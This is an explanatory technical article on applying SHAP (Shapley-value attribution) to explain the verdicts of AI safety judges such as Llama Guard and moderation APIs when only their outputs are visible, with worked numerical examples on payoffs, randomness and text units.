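# Explaining safety judgements with SHAP when only the judge's outputs are visible

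## Safety judges, output-only access and the Shapley value

A safety judge is a classifier or language model that labels a text safe or unsafe. The text may be a prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. Companies use judges in live products to block harmful requests and answers, and researchers use them on benchmarks that contain more responses than people could read. Most judges return little more than a verdict, so anyone who wants to know which part of a text led to the verdict has to infer it from the judge's inputs and outputs.

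SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining a model's output. The explainer (the program that builds the explanation) edits the text, sends each edited version to the judge and records how the output changes. It then divides the total change among the parts of the text, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's proceeds among cooperating players. Each part's share is called its attribution.

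### Kinds of judge

The simplest safety judges are small text classifiers. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) includes one that takes a prompt and returns two probabilities, one for safe and one for unsafe.

Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned only to label text, are usually larger. The best-known name for this type comes from Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), which covered both the input and the output of a conversation. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazard categories that the text violates. In the example on NVIDIA's page for the model, the question is how to make a bomb, and the output is "unsafe" followed by the code for indiscriminate weapons.

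Instead of training a judge, a developer can write instructions for a general-purpose model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) did this with six models, including GPT-4o-Mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemma-3-27B. Each model received a query and a response and answered six yes/no questions, such as whether the response was safe and whether it carried warnings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used twelve judge prompts written around one definition of harm. Some had the model split the response into claims and assess each, others called for one overall assessment, and half began by describing the model as a senior safety expert. An explanation of a prompted judge's verdict applies to the model and its instructions together, so it may not hold for the same model under a reworded prompt.

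Some judges exist only as a hosted service. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared specialist guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models given a classifier prompt on the same 7,232 prompts. The models returned compact JSON, the words "harmful" and "unharmful", or yes/no scores, which had to be parsed into binary labels before the results could be compared.

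### Who needs a verdict explained

Developers mostly want explanations because of false alarms. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 4 on chatbot outputs, which NVIDIA reproduces, the model caught 41% to 69% of unsafe outputs and flagged 3% to 11% of safe ones, depending on the test set. The false-alarm rate also varies with the kind of harmless text. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a software wrapper for the older Llama Guard 3, reports on its *Llama Guard* page that the model flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set and 12.6% of those in OR-Bench. XSTest's safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests. If a judge flags a question about killing a frozen computer program, the developer would like to know whether the word "killing" triggered the flag.

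Judges are also prone to misclassify borderline responses, which are harmless but meet some of the criteria for harm. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) therefore built a test set around them. One type is the useless affirmation, where a chatbot answers a harmful request with "Sure" or "I'd be happy to help" and then provides nothing. A judge that flags such a response may be reacting to the cheerful opening, but the verdict alone isn't enough to confirm this.

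Human reviewers have to uphold or overturn blocks on responses that may be several pages long, and they can't tell from a one-word verdict where to start reading. Auditors want to know whether verdicts depend on the content of a text or on something incidental, such as the name of a religious group. Outside auditors often have only a customer's access to the judge.

Some setups ask the judge to explain its label. One judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, requests a JSON object with a yes/no label followed by a reason. A model that writes from left to right has therefore already produced the label when it starts on the reason. The reason may still be accurate, but the format doesn't guarantee it. Testing it would mean changing the judged text and checking whether the label changes, which SHAP does systematically.

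### Output-only access

An explainer has output-only access when it can send texts to the judge and read its outputs but cannot see the judge's weights, gradients or activations. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of interpretation methods for language-model safety, calls the methods that suit this situation perturbation-based, because they modify the input and observe the output. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model), so they need the weights. Methods that work on internals look for safety-related patterns in the activations of particular layers.

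Access depends on the interface as much as on the model. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama Guard 3 and inspect every weight. Someone who uses the same model through Mozilla.ai's wrapper gets a verdict, category codes, the raw generated text and token counts, but no score or marked passages. The verdict is then a hard label, meaning it has no probability attached. Output-only methods are useful even when the weights are open, because the same procedure can work for a downloadable guard model and a hosted service. Lee and colleagues name two drawbacks of these methods. They need many queries, which are expensive, and the edited texts can be so unnatural that the judge's behaviour on them is misleading.

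"Response-only" can describe either an explainer that works only from the judge's responses, which is output-only access, or a judge that receives a chatbot's response without the prompt that led to it. A judge may receive the whole conversation or only the response, whether its weights are open or closed.

A judge's verdicts depend on what it is shown. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave judges the prompt without the response and tested how well they predicted whether the whole interaction was unsafe. It measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe case ranks above every safe one. Off-the-shelf judges scored between 0.04 and 0.30, and fine-tuning on the task raised the best prompt-only score to 0.51. Adding the response helped only the models built to read one. An explanation of a verdict on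 a response should therefore state whether the judge also saw the prompt. If it did, the explainer can hold the prompt fixed and edit only the response, and the attributions then describe the parts of that response as an answer to that prompt.

### The Shapley value

Shapley considered games in which any group of players can cooperate and a function $v$ gives the amount each group can win. For text, the players are units, such as words or sentences, that each receive one attribution. A coalition $T$ is the set of units the explainer keeps when it removes the rest. The payoff $v(T)$ is the number the explainer reads from the judge's output for the resulting text, such as the probability of "unsafe". The judge still returns an output when the explainer removes every unit, and the payoff in that case, $v(\varnothing)$, is the baseline. A removal rule specifies whether a removed unit is deleted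 or replaced with a mask token or other text.

Now start from the empty text and put the units back one at a time, in random order. Each unit changes the payoff by some amount at the moment it goes in. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the expected size of that change when all orders are equally likely. With $P_i$ for the set of units that precede unit $i$:

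$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right]$$

Many orders place the same set of units ahead of $i$. Grouping those orders together gives the version that most papers print, where $N$ is the set of all units and $n$ is their number:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $T$ come before $i$. There are $|T|!$ ways to arrange the units before $i$ and $(n-|T|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $n!$ orders. For three units, the weight is 1/3 when $T$ is empty, 1/6 when $T$ contains one of the other two units, and 1/3 when it contains both.

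The argument for averaging over orders is a uniqueness theorem. Only this formula satisfies four conditions, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the total change in payoff, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Game theorists normally set the payoff of the empty coalition to zero, but a judge's baseline is rarely zero, so it has to be subtracted. Symmetry means that if two units always change the payoff by the same amount, whichever coalition they join, they receive the same attribution. A null player is a unit that doesn't change the payoff of any coalition, and its attribution is zero.

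Additivity, or linearity in its slightly stronger form, concerns combined payoffs. If a company averages the probabilities from two judges, the attributions for that average are the averages of the two judges' attributions. This no longer holds if the company takes the higher probability, or converts each probability into a hard label before combining them, because neither operation is a weighted sum of the probabilities.

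Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, attributes three axioms to Shapley's 1953 paper. The entry has no separate null player axiom because it states efficiency for any coalition that accounts for all of the game's winnings, which leaves nothing for players outside that coalition. Neyman's own result matters more for explaining a single verdict, where one judge and one text give exactly one game. He proved that the axioms determine the formula uniquely even when they apply only to that game and to the games one can build by adding and subtracting its subgames.

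Researchers had applied Shapley values to predictive models before SHAP, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) credit three earlier methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They added a common framework by observing that six existing explanation methods all approximate the model as a baseline plus one number, the attribution, for each feature that is present. They then required three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the model's output on the full input. Missingness requires features that the input lacks to have zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, the feature's attribution does not fall. Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with all three properties.

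Lundberg and Lee define the payoff $v(T)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $T$. When no features are known, this is the model's average prediction. An explainer for a safety judge usually replaces the expected output with the judge's actual output on one edited text. For example, the SHAP baseline in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* masks subsets of a prompt's tokens and measures the change in the probability of "unsafe". Output-only access also rules out some SHAP methods, such as Deep SHAP, which passes values backwards through the layers of a neural network.

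### Three sentences, worked in full

Suppose a chatbot's response contains two threatening sentences, S1 and S2, and a disclaimer, S3, that none of this is serious. The judge returns the probability that a response is unsafe. To leave a sentence out of a coalition, the explainer deletes it from the response. The three sentences form eight possible coalitions, few enough to check by hand, and the payoffs here are invented.

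| Sentences kept | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| S1 | 0.90 |
| S2 | 0.90 |
| S3 | 0.02 |
| S1, S2 | 0.96 |
| S1, S3 | 0.70 |
| S2, S3 | 0.70 |
| S1, S2, S3 | 0.92 |

The total to divide is 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90. The sentences can be added back in six different orders, and each cell below gives the change in the payoff when that sentence is added.

| Order | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
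| S1, S2, S3 | 0.88 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| S1, S3, S2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| S2, S1, S3 | 0.06 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| S2, S3, S1 | 0.22 | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| S3, S1, S2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| S3, S2, S1 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.08 |

Every row sums to 0.90, so the averages do too, as the efficiency property requires. The two threats have identical payoffs in every comparable coalition, so they receive equal attributions. On its own, the disclaimer leaves the probability at the baseline of 0.02, and someone who tested it only in isolation would take it for a null player. But it lowers the probability by 0.20 when added to a single threat and by 0.04 when added to both. Its attribution of −0.08 is the average of these three cases. A developer might well want this number, because judge instructions sometimes address disclaimers directly. For example, one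 prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* mentions responses that open with a disclaimer and then give the harmful content.

### Leave-one-out and redundancy

Leave-one-out needs fewer queries, four instead of eight in the example. The explainer deletes one unit from the full text, records the drop in the payoff, and restores the unit before deleting the next. Deleting S1 lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.70, so S1 gets 0.22. S2 also gets 0.22. Deleting the disclaimer, S3, raises the probability to 0.96, so S3 gets −0.04. These values sum to 0.40, but the judge's output changed by 0.90.

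The missing half is due to redundancy, since either threat is nearly enough for the verdict. S1 and S2 each raise the probability by 0.88 alone, but together they raise it by 0.94 rather than the sum, 1.76. When leave-one-out deletes S1, S2 still keeps the probability high, and vice versa, so leave-one-out credits neither sentence with the effect they share. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which S1 is added before S2, where S1 raises the probability by the full 0.88.

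Splitting the payoffs into solo effects and interactions makes the arithmetic exact. The solo effects are 0.88 for each threat and 0 for the disclaimer. The interaction between the two threats is 0.94 − 1.76 = −0.82. Each threat has an interaction of −0.20 with the disclaimer, and the remaining +0.36 is the joint interaction of all three sentences. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the sentences involved, so S1 receives 0.88 − 0.41 − 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.49. Leave-one-out gives each sentence the full value of every interaction it takes part in, so S1 receives 0.88 − 0.82 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.22, and the −0.82 is counted twice in the leave-one-out total.

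Leave-one-out does worse when the threats are perfectly redundant. If the judge returned 0.92 whenever at least one threat was present, with or without the disclaimer, leave-one-out would assign zero to all three sentences, even though the judge rates the response 92% likely to be unsafe.

Shapley worked through an economic version of this in his 1967 paper. Some traders hold right-hand gloves, others left-hand gloves, and only a pair is worth a dollar. With two right gloves and one left glove, the group loses nothing if either right glove is removed, and under pure competition the price of a right glove would fall to zero. The Shapley value still gives each owner of a right glove about 17 cents, because in some orders of arrival that owner completes the pair.

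Leave-one-out still correctly measures the effect of deleting a sentence, which is often useful to know. Suppose the judge's operator blocks any response that scores above 0.5. Deleting S1 lowers the score to 0.70, so the response is still blocked. A reviewer who took S1's Shapley value of 0.49 as the effect of deletion would expect a score of 0.43 and a response that passes. Local accuracy guarantees a match with the judge's output only on the full text, and the attributions don't predict its output on edited versions.

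The worked example also makes two simplifications that may not hold in practice. First, it assumes that each coalition has one fixed payoff. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the Shapley value presupposes deterministic outputs and that most applications run language models with deliberate randomness. Second, the example has only three units. The number of coalitions doubles with each unit added, so a response of twenty sentences has 1,048,576 of them, each needing a call to the judge. For texts of ordinary length, explainers therefore estimate the values from a sample of coalitions, with methods such as KernelSHAP.

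## Choosing what to measure in the judge's output

The three-sentence example used the probability of "unsafe" as its payoff. Many judges instead return a bare label, a score for each type of harm or a paragraph of reasoning, and the explainer has to turn that output into one number per coalition. Different choices of number can produce quite different attributions for the same judge and response.

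### What current judges return

OpenAI's moderation service returns more than most judges do. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, lists an overall flag, a yes/no flag for each of thirteen harm categories, and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each category. Anyone using SHAP has to choose which of these scores to explain. A threat of violence could raise both the "violence" and the "harassment/threatening" scores, and the sentence that contributes most to one may contribute little to the other. The scores also differ in quality. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Attributions for the weaker score can correctly show what affected it and still be a poor guide to what is harmful.

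OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibrating. If an upgrade happened during an explainer's run, some payoffs would come from one judge and the rest from another, so requesting a dated version is safer than requesting the "latest" one.

The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the verdict on the first line, so the probability of the first word is a natural payoff. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same approach for the older model, using the first token's probability as the "unsafe" score and then applying a threshold.

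An explainer has to use the probability of the same word every time, whichever word the judge writes. It is easy to use the probability of the written word by mistake. In a Hugging Face thread called *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, one user's code printed 0.9998 for a harmless exchange about killing a process in Linux, but this was the probability of the written word, "safe". An explainer that used this number would record almost no change when the verdict flipped from a confident "safe" to a confident "unsafe".

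APIs for general-purpose models often don't return these probabilities. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that GPT-5 and Claude gave none, while GPT-4 and Gemini gave them only for the most likely tokens. If the list is short, "unsafe" can be missing from it when the judge is confident that a text is safe. We can then infer only that the probability of "unsafe" is no higher than the lowest one listed.

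Some judges have more than two labels. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven guard models on chatbots' responses to disguised harmful queries in Chinese. One of the models, Qwen3Guard, can return a third label, which they mapped to "disputed". When they counted disputed verdicts as safe, Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of unsafe responses and 7% of safe ones. When they counted them as unsafe, the figures rose to 60% and 15%. Anyone using SHAP to explain such a judge also has to decide how to count the third label when scoring each coalition.

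Yang and colleagues also had to discard outputs that fitted no label, including 625 from NVIDIA's NemoGuard and 119 from WildGuard out of roughly 35,500 each. An explainer will probably get more of these outputs, because edited texts are odder than natural ones. If it counts them as safe, any sentence whose removal merely produces an output that fits no label will look like a cause of the "unsafe" verdict. Querying the judge again, or reporting the coalition as missing, avoids this.

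### Probability or log-odds

When the judge does give a probability $p$, the explainer can use it directly or convert it to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds are 0 at $p = 0.5$, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, and they keep growing as $p$ approaches 1. The blog post uses a third option, the log probability of one chosen token. Here are the attributions for the three-sentence response under each of these payoffs and under two versions of a hard label. S1 and S2 are the threats and S3 is the disclaimer.

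| Payoff | S1 | S2 | S3 | Sum before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.90 |
| Log-odds of "unsafe" | 3.51 | 3.51 | −0.70 | 6.33 |
| Log probability of "unsafe" | 1.96 | 1.96 | −0.10 | 3.83 |
| Log probability of "safe" | −1.55 | −1.55 | 0.60 | −2.51 |
| Hard label, cut at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Hard label, cut at 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1.00 |

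The rows use different units, so values can only be compared within a row. The disclaimer has about 16% of the weight of a threat in probability and 20% in log-odds.

The gap arises near the top of the scale, where the judge is nearly certain and its probability has little room to move. The disclaimer lowers the probability only a fifth as much when both threats are present as when one is. Log-odds make these small movements more visible. On that scale, the drop is 0.74 with both threats and 1.35 with one, so the first is more than half the second.

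Log-odds also magnify small differences near 0, where this is less desirable. Suppose the judge returned 0.0002 instead of 0.02 for the empty text and for the disclaimer alone. The difference wouldn't matter to anyone running a moderation system, and in probability each threat's attribution rises only from 0.49 to 0.50. In log-odds, it rises from 3.51 to 5.83. If an API rounds a score to exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite. The explainer then has to cap them, and the choice of cap partly determines the attributions.

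Log probabilities have a different problem, which is that the attributions depend on which token the explainer tracks. The disclaimer has 5% of a threat's weight if the explainer tracks "unsafe" and 39% if it tracks "safe", even though the two probabilities always sum to one in this example. Log-odds avoid this choice because they are the difference between the two log probabilities. By additivity, their attributions are the difference between the two rows.

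Probability is easier to use for a reviewer who knows that the operator blocks anything above 0.5. Log-odds suit a developer who wants to know what makes an already confident judge more confident.

### Severity scores

A prompted judge can also rate the severity of harm, say from 1 to 5, which is different from confidence. OpenAI's scores reflect how confident the model is that a text belongs in a category, so an obvious but mild insult could score higher than an ambiguous but much more serious threat. If the operator cares about how bad a response is, a severity rating is closer to what they want explained.

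Shapley values subtract and average payoffs, which treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5. Nothing in the judge's instructions guarantees that these steps are equal. Suppose a judge rates the example 1 with no threat, 4 with one threat, 3 with one threat and the disclaimer, 5 with both threats, and 4 for the full response. Each threat gets 1.83 and the disclaimer gets −0.67. If the operator considers the top grade far worse than the others and counts it as 10, the order of the grades stays the same, but each threat gets 2.67 and the disclaimer gets −2.33. An explanation of a severity score therefore needs to include the numbers assigned to the grades, and it's worth checking whether the ranking of sentences stays the same when the grades are spaced differently.

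A coarse scale also hides any change smaller than one grade. If the judge's output includes the probabilities of the grade tokens, the explainer can use the average grade weighted by those probabilities. This average captures the smaller changes but still assumes that the grades are equally spaced.

### Hard labels

With a hard label, the payoff is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". If the judge's threshold is 0.5, every coalition that contains a threat scores 1 and the other two coalitions score 0. The threats split the total equally and the disclaimer gets zero. The disclaimer still lowers the judge's probability of "unsafe", but never enough to change a label, so it is a null player for this payoff. Leave-one-out gives zero to all three sentences, because each threat is redundant when the other is present.

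When the threshold is raised to 0.8, the disclaimer reappears with a value of −0.33, because it now brings a response that contains one threat below the threshold. The judge's probabilities are the same in both cases. A hard-label explanation therefore depends partly on the operator's choice of threshold, which someone outside the company may not know.

Measuring only the judge's label is sometimes enough. A user whose message has been blocked wants to know what got it blocked, and a sentence that only nudged the score didn't. But *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* rightly warns that explanations from a fixed class will be much rougher, because the explainer detects only changes in the most likely answer. For a long response with several violations, most of the coalitions it samples may get the same label, which leaves very little variation in the output to divide among the sentences.

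In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) also work only from a classifier's outputs, but they try to recover what each label means. The classifiers they study, including a toxicity detector and a jailbreak detector, return only hard labels. A language model writes sentences around words from the dictionary database WordNet, and the classifier labels them. For labels that rarely come up this way, such as "jailbreak", the researchers add paraphrases and a collection of harmful sentences.

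A second model then encodes each sentence as a vector, adds random noise and decodes the result into a variant of the sentence. The method searches for the largest amount of noise at which, say, 70% of the variants keep the label, to find sentences that are far from the label's boundary. Finally, a language model summarises what the best of these sentences have in common.

Du and colleagues sampled new sentences from each recovered region and checked whether the classifier gave them the expected label. It did so 92.24% of the time on average across five classifiers, with 91% for "toxic" and 84% for "jailbreak". The summaries are less impressive. The one for "toxic" was "irrationality, harm", which is at least recognisable, but the one for "jailbreak" was "fulfillment, prerequisites", which an auditor could do little with.

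None of this explains why one particular response got its label, but it does suggest a way to get a graded payoff from a hard-label judge. The explainer could write twenty paraphrases of each coalition's text and use the share that the judge labels "unsafe" as the payoff. A disclaimer might flip the label for a few of the paraphrases even if it never does so for the exact wording. This takes twenty times as many queries, and the attributions then describe the judge's behaviour on similar texts as well as on the response itself.

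### Judges that answer differently each time

A language model that samples its output can label the same text "unsafe" on one call and "safe" on the next. The explainer can then use the share of "unsafe" labels among repeated verdicts as the payoff. If the true rate of "unsafe" verdicts is $p$, the standard error of this share over $m$ independent verdicts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. When $p = 0.7$, the standard error is 0.145 with ten verdicts and 0.046 with a hundred.

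Suppose the judge in the example samples its labels, returning "unsafe" at the rates given by the probabilities. With ten verdicts for each of the eight coalitions, the disclaimer's attribution of −0.08 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign and suggest that the disclaimer made the response look less safe. A hundred verdicts per coalition reduces the standard error to about 0.02, but takes 800 calls to explain three sentences. If the judge exposes its probabilities, one call per coalition is enough and avoids this sampling error.

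Judges that write out their reasoning before the label are an exception. The reasoning usually determines the label, and the label's probability applies only to that one chain of reasoning. Averaging repeated verdicts accounts for the different reasoning the judge might have written.

The share also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.7 to "unsafe" at temperature 1 will write it 70% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the log-odds are five times as large, so if "safe" is the only other option, the judge writes "unsafe" about 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise therefore makes the payoff close to a hard label.

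*llmSHAP* examines how random outputs affect the Shapley axioms. Efficiency, the property that the attributions add up to the change in the payoff, relies on cancellation. For instance, the payoff for the coalition of S2 and S3 has a weight of −1/3 in S1's attribution and +1/6 in each of the other two, so it drops out of the sum. But efficiency is no longer guaranteed if the explainer calls the judge independently each time a coalition comes up. The judge may return "safe" for this coalition when the explainer calculates S1's attribution and "unsafe" when it calculates the other two, and the attributions then add up to 1/3 too much.

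Caching makes the attributions add up correctly. The explainer queries the judge once per coalition and reuses the stored answer, which also cuts the calls for three sentences from 24 to 8. The attributions are then exact Shapley values for the stored answers. *llmSHAP* acknowledges that caching may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. If the judge happens to return an unrepresentative verdict for one coalition, that verdict affects every attribution, and the output doesn't show that anything was uncertain.

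The paper also proves that symmetry and the null player axiom hold under random redraws, but only when the observed payoffs happen to match. A sentence that has no effect on the judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts will still usually get a nonzero attribution, because the draws with and without it differ by chance, and caching doesn't prevent this. The sensible compromise is to collect many verdicts per coalition, cache their average, and publish the standard errors with the attributions.

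The experiment in *llmSHAP* gives only limited practical support for any of this. It used one model, gpt-4.1-mini, at temperature 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, each treated as a unit, and asked for the likely disease. The payoff was the embedding similarity between the model's answer to a subset of symptoms and its answer to the full list. The researchers compared three shortcuts with the uncached Shapley calculation. The cached version agreed with it most consistently as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out fluctuated. A method that computed Shapley values within a moving window of three symptoms fell in between.

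However, the uncached calculation, which the paper calls its gold standard, is random and fails the efficiency property, so agreement with it shows only that two noisy calculations give similar results. The paper presents the experiment as an illustration of its theory. Its task, diagnosis from a list of symptoms, is also quite different from judging whether a paragraph is safe.

### Free-text answers

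Some judges return a written assessment with no fixed label. One way to get a number from it is to measure how much the assessment changes when parts of the prompt are removed. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for chatbots in general. It compares each new answer with the original using the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts that give more weight to rarer words. A part of the prompt matters if the answers stay closer to the original when it is present.

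This payoff compares wording, so it can miss a judge's verdict. "Unsafe: the response threatens the reader" and "Safe: the response never threatens the reader" share most of their words but give opposite verdicts. "Unsafe: it contains a promise of violence" gives the same verdict as the first but shares almost no other words with it. If the judge answers in a single word, the similarity is 1 or 0, and the payoff is a hard label again. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list better similarity measures as future work, but for a judge it is simpler to extract the label from the text and ignore the rest.

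The method also departs from the Shapley formula. It takes the average similarity over sampled combinations that include a unit, subtracts the average over those that don't, and normalises the results. This weights all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large ones. In the three-sentence example, using all eight coalitions and the original probabilities as payoffs, the difference in averages is 0.46 for each threat and −0.11 for the disclaimer. These sum to 0.81, whereas Shapley values would sum to 0.90, the full change in the judge's output.

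Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into ordinary prompts and checked whether TokenSHAP gave them less importance than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for importance scores assigned at random. Random scores should show a gap near zero, but in this test they produced one about half as large as TokenSHAP's.

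Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They argue that attribution methods were developed for tabular data and fixed sets of answers, and that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. Their alternative, which does not divide credit among words, replaces one word at a time with near-synonyms from GPT-4, samples many answers to the original and altered prompts, and converts the answers to embeddings. It then measures the distance between the two groups of answers and repeatedly shuffles answers between the groups to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. This gives each word an effect size and a p-value.

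This method handles randomness better than a single cached answer does, but it measures only how the judge reacts when a near-synonym replaces a word. A near-synonym of "kill" is still a threat, so a judge could depend heavily on the word and not react to the swap. Because the method changes one word at a time, it can also miss words that matter but are redundant with others, as leave-one-out does.

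The objection is strong against similarity payoffs, where the number being divided depends on the choice of embedding. It is much weaker against a judge with two labels, because the probability of "unsafe" has a fixed meaning, and Rauba and colleagues accept that attribution methods have worked on closed tasks such as text classification. Their comparison of distributions is still useful. For a judge whose verdicts vary randomly between runs, the equivalent is to test whether the share of "unsafe" verdicts differs between two versions of a text by more than chance would explain.

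### What stays fixed

The usual choice is to keep the policy and the user's prompt fixed and edit only the response, which matches how many judges work. Meta's template for Llama Guard 4, for example, includes the list of harm categories and the whole conversation, with an instruction to assess only the last message. With this choice, the baseline is the judge's output for the prompt followed by an empty response. This baseline may be well above zero if the prompt is alarming, and the attributions don't include it.

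Treating the prompt as a unit too changes the numbers considerably. Suppose a user asks whether a certain dose would be fatal, and the chatbot replies "Yes, that would do it". The judge returns 0.02 when both are missing, 0.10 for either one alone and 0.90 for the two together. With the question fixed, the reply gets 0.80. If both are units, each gets 0.44, because the harm comes from their combination and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Both results are correct, but 0.80 is the one to report to a developer who controls only the chatbot's replies.

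Editing the prompt while keeping the response fixed tests whether the judge relies on context that it should ignore. For example, Yang and colleagues describe a user who asked for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering. The chatbot translated it faithfully. Their benchmark counts the response as unsafe, but one judge, YuFeng-XGuard, passed it, and they suggest that it treated the request as a harmless translation task. Editing only the response could not test this suggestion, but an explainer could test it by removing the request to translate and keeping the Chinese text fixed. If the judge then flagged the text, that would support the suggestion.

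SHAP can also treat parts of the judge's policy as units. Deleting one harm category from the judge's instructions shows whether the verdict depended on it. This helps whoever writes the instructions, but it doesn't show a reviewer where in the response to look.

If the explainer edits the prompt and has the chatbot write a new response each time, the payoff depends on both the chatbot and the judge. A word in the prompt may receive a high attribution because it changed what the chatbot wrote, even if the judge would have treated the word itself as irrelevant. The choice of chatbot therefore matters. On the same 9,415 queries, the four chatbots Yang and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses between 11% and 28% of the time.

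## Choosing the units of text and how to remove them

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al., 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, by three choices: how the method removes parts of the input, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each part's influence. For a safety judge, the payoff determines the behaviour and the Shapley formula determines the summary. The explainer still needs a removal rule, and someone must first decide how to divide the text into units.

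### Tokens, words, sentences and concepts

A response of 150 words might contain ten sentences. If the units are sentences, there are 1,024 coalitions, and an explainer can send all of them to the judge. If the units are words, there are about 10^45 coalitions, so the explainer has to estimate the SHAP values from a tiny sample. Using tokens creates even more units, because language models split rarer words into pieces.

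Tokens are also awkward units for an outsider, who may not know how a closed judge splits its text. Deleting part of a word can produce a different word. If the explainer's tokeniser splits "disarm" into "dis" and "arm", removing the first piece from "disarm the bomb" leaves "arm the bomb". SHAP would then credit the fragment "dis" with making the response safer. That correctly describes how the judge scored the two texts, but it is little use to a reviewer.

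Words are easier to read than tokens, but meaning often spans several words. Suppose a judge returns 0.92 when a response contains the whole phrase "burn it down" and 0.02 when any of the three words is missing. SHAP gives each word a third of the difference, 0.30, so "it" looks as dangerous as "burn". If the phrase is treated as a single unit, it gets the full 0.90.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives a milder example from FinBERT, a model that scores the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. In a sentence about a company's "strong earnings", "strong" received an attribution of 0.95 and "earnings" only 0.05. Changing "strong" to "stable" lowered the sentence's score slightly, from 0.94 to 0.87, but the attributions became 0.57 for "stable" and 0.34 for "earnings". Chen and Guo suggest that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. Someone who saw only the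 0.34 might conclude that FinBERT treats "earnings" as a positive word, when most of that number depends on the word before it.

Using whole sentences as units keeps such phrases together, but each sentence gets only one number, even if it contains both a dangerous instruction and a harmless introduction to it. This is precise enough for a reviewer looking for the right place in a three-page response. A developer who suspects that the word "killing" caused a false alarm needs to use single words as units instead.

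Another option is to skip words that carry little meaning by themselves. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, which uses only content words, such as nouns and verbs, as units and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts. Each "concept" is a single word. Words like "the" and "is" always stay in the text, which halves the computation time.

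This shortcut is risky for safety judges. "I will not help you build a bomb" is a refusal because of the word "not", and a method that never removes "not" can't give it an attribution. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptX may overlook negation.

### Merging units changes the attributions

A paragraph's attribution generally differs from the sum of its sentences' attributions. In the three-sentence example, the threats S1 and S2 get 0.49 each and the disclaimer S3 gets −0.08, so S1 and S3 sum to 0.41. Suppose S1 and S3 are merged into one unit, as if they formed a paragraph. Adding this unit first raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.02 to 0.70, and adding it after S2 raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.92. The unit's attribution is the average of these two increases, 0.68 and 0.02, which is 0.35 rather than 0.41.

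| Units | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 and S3 separate | 0.49, 0.49, −0.08 | 0.90 |
| S1 and S3 merged | 0.35 for the pair, 0.55 for S2 | 0.90 |
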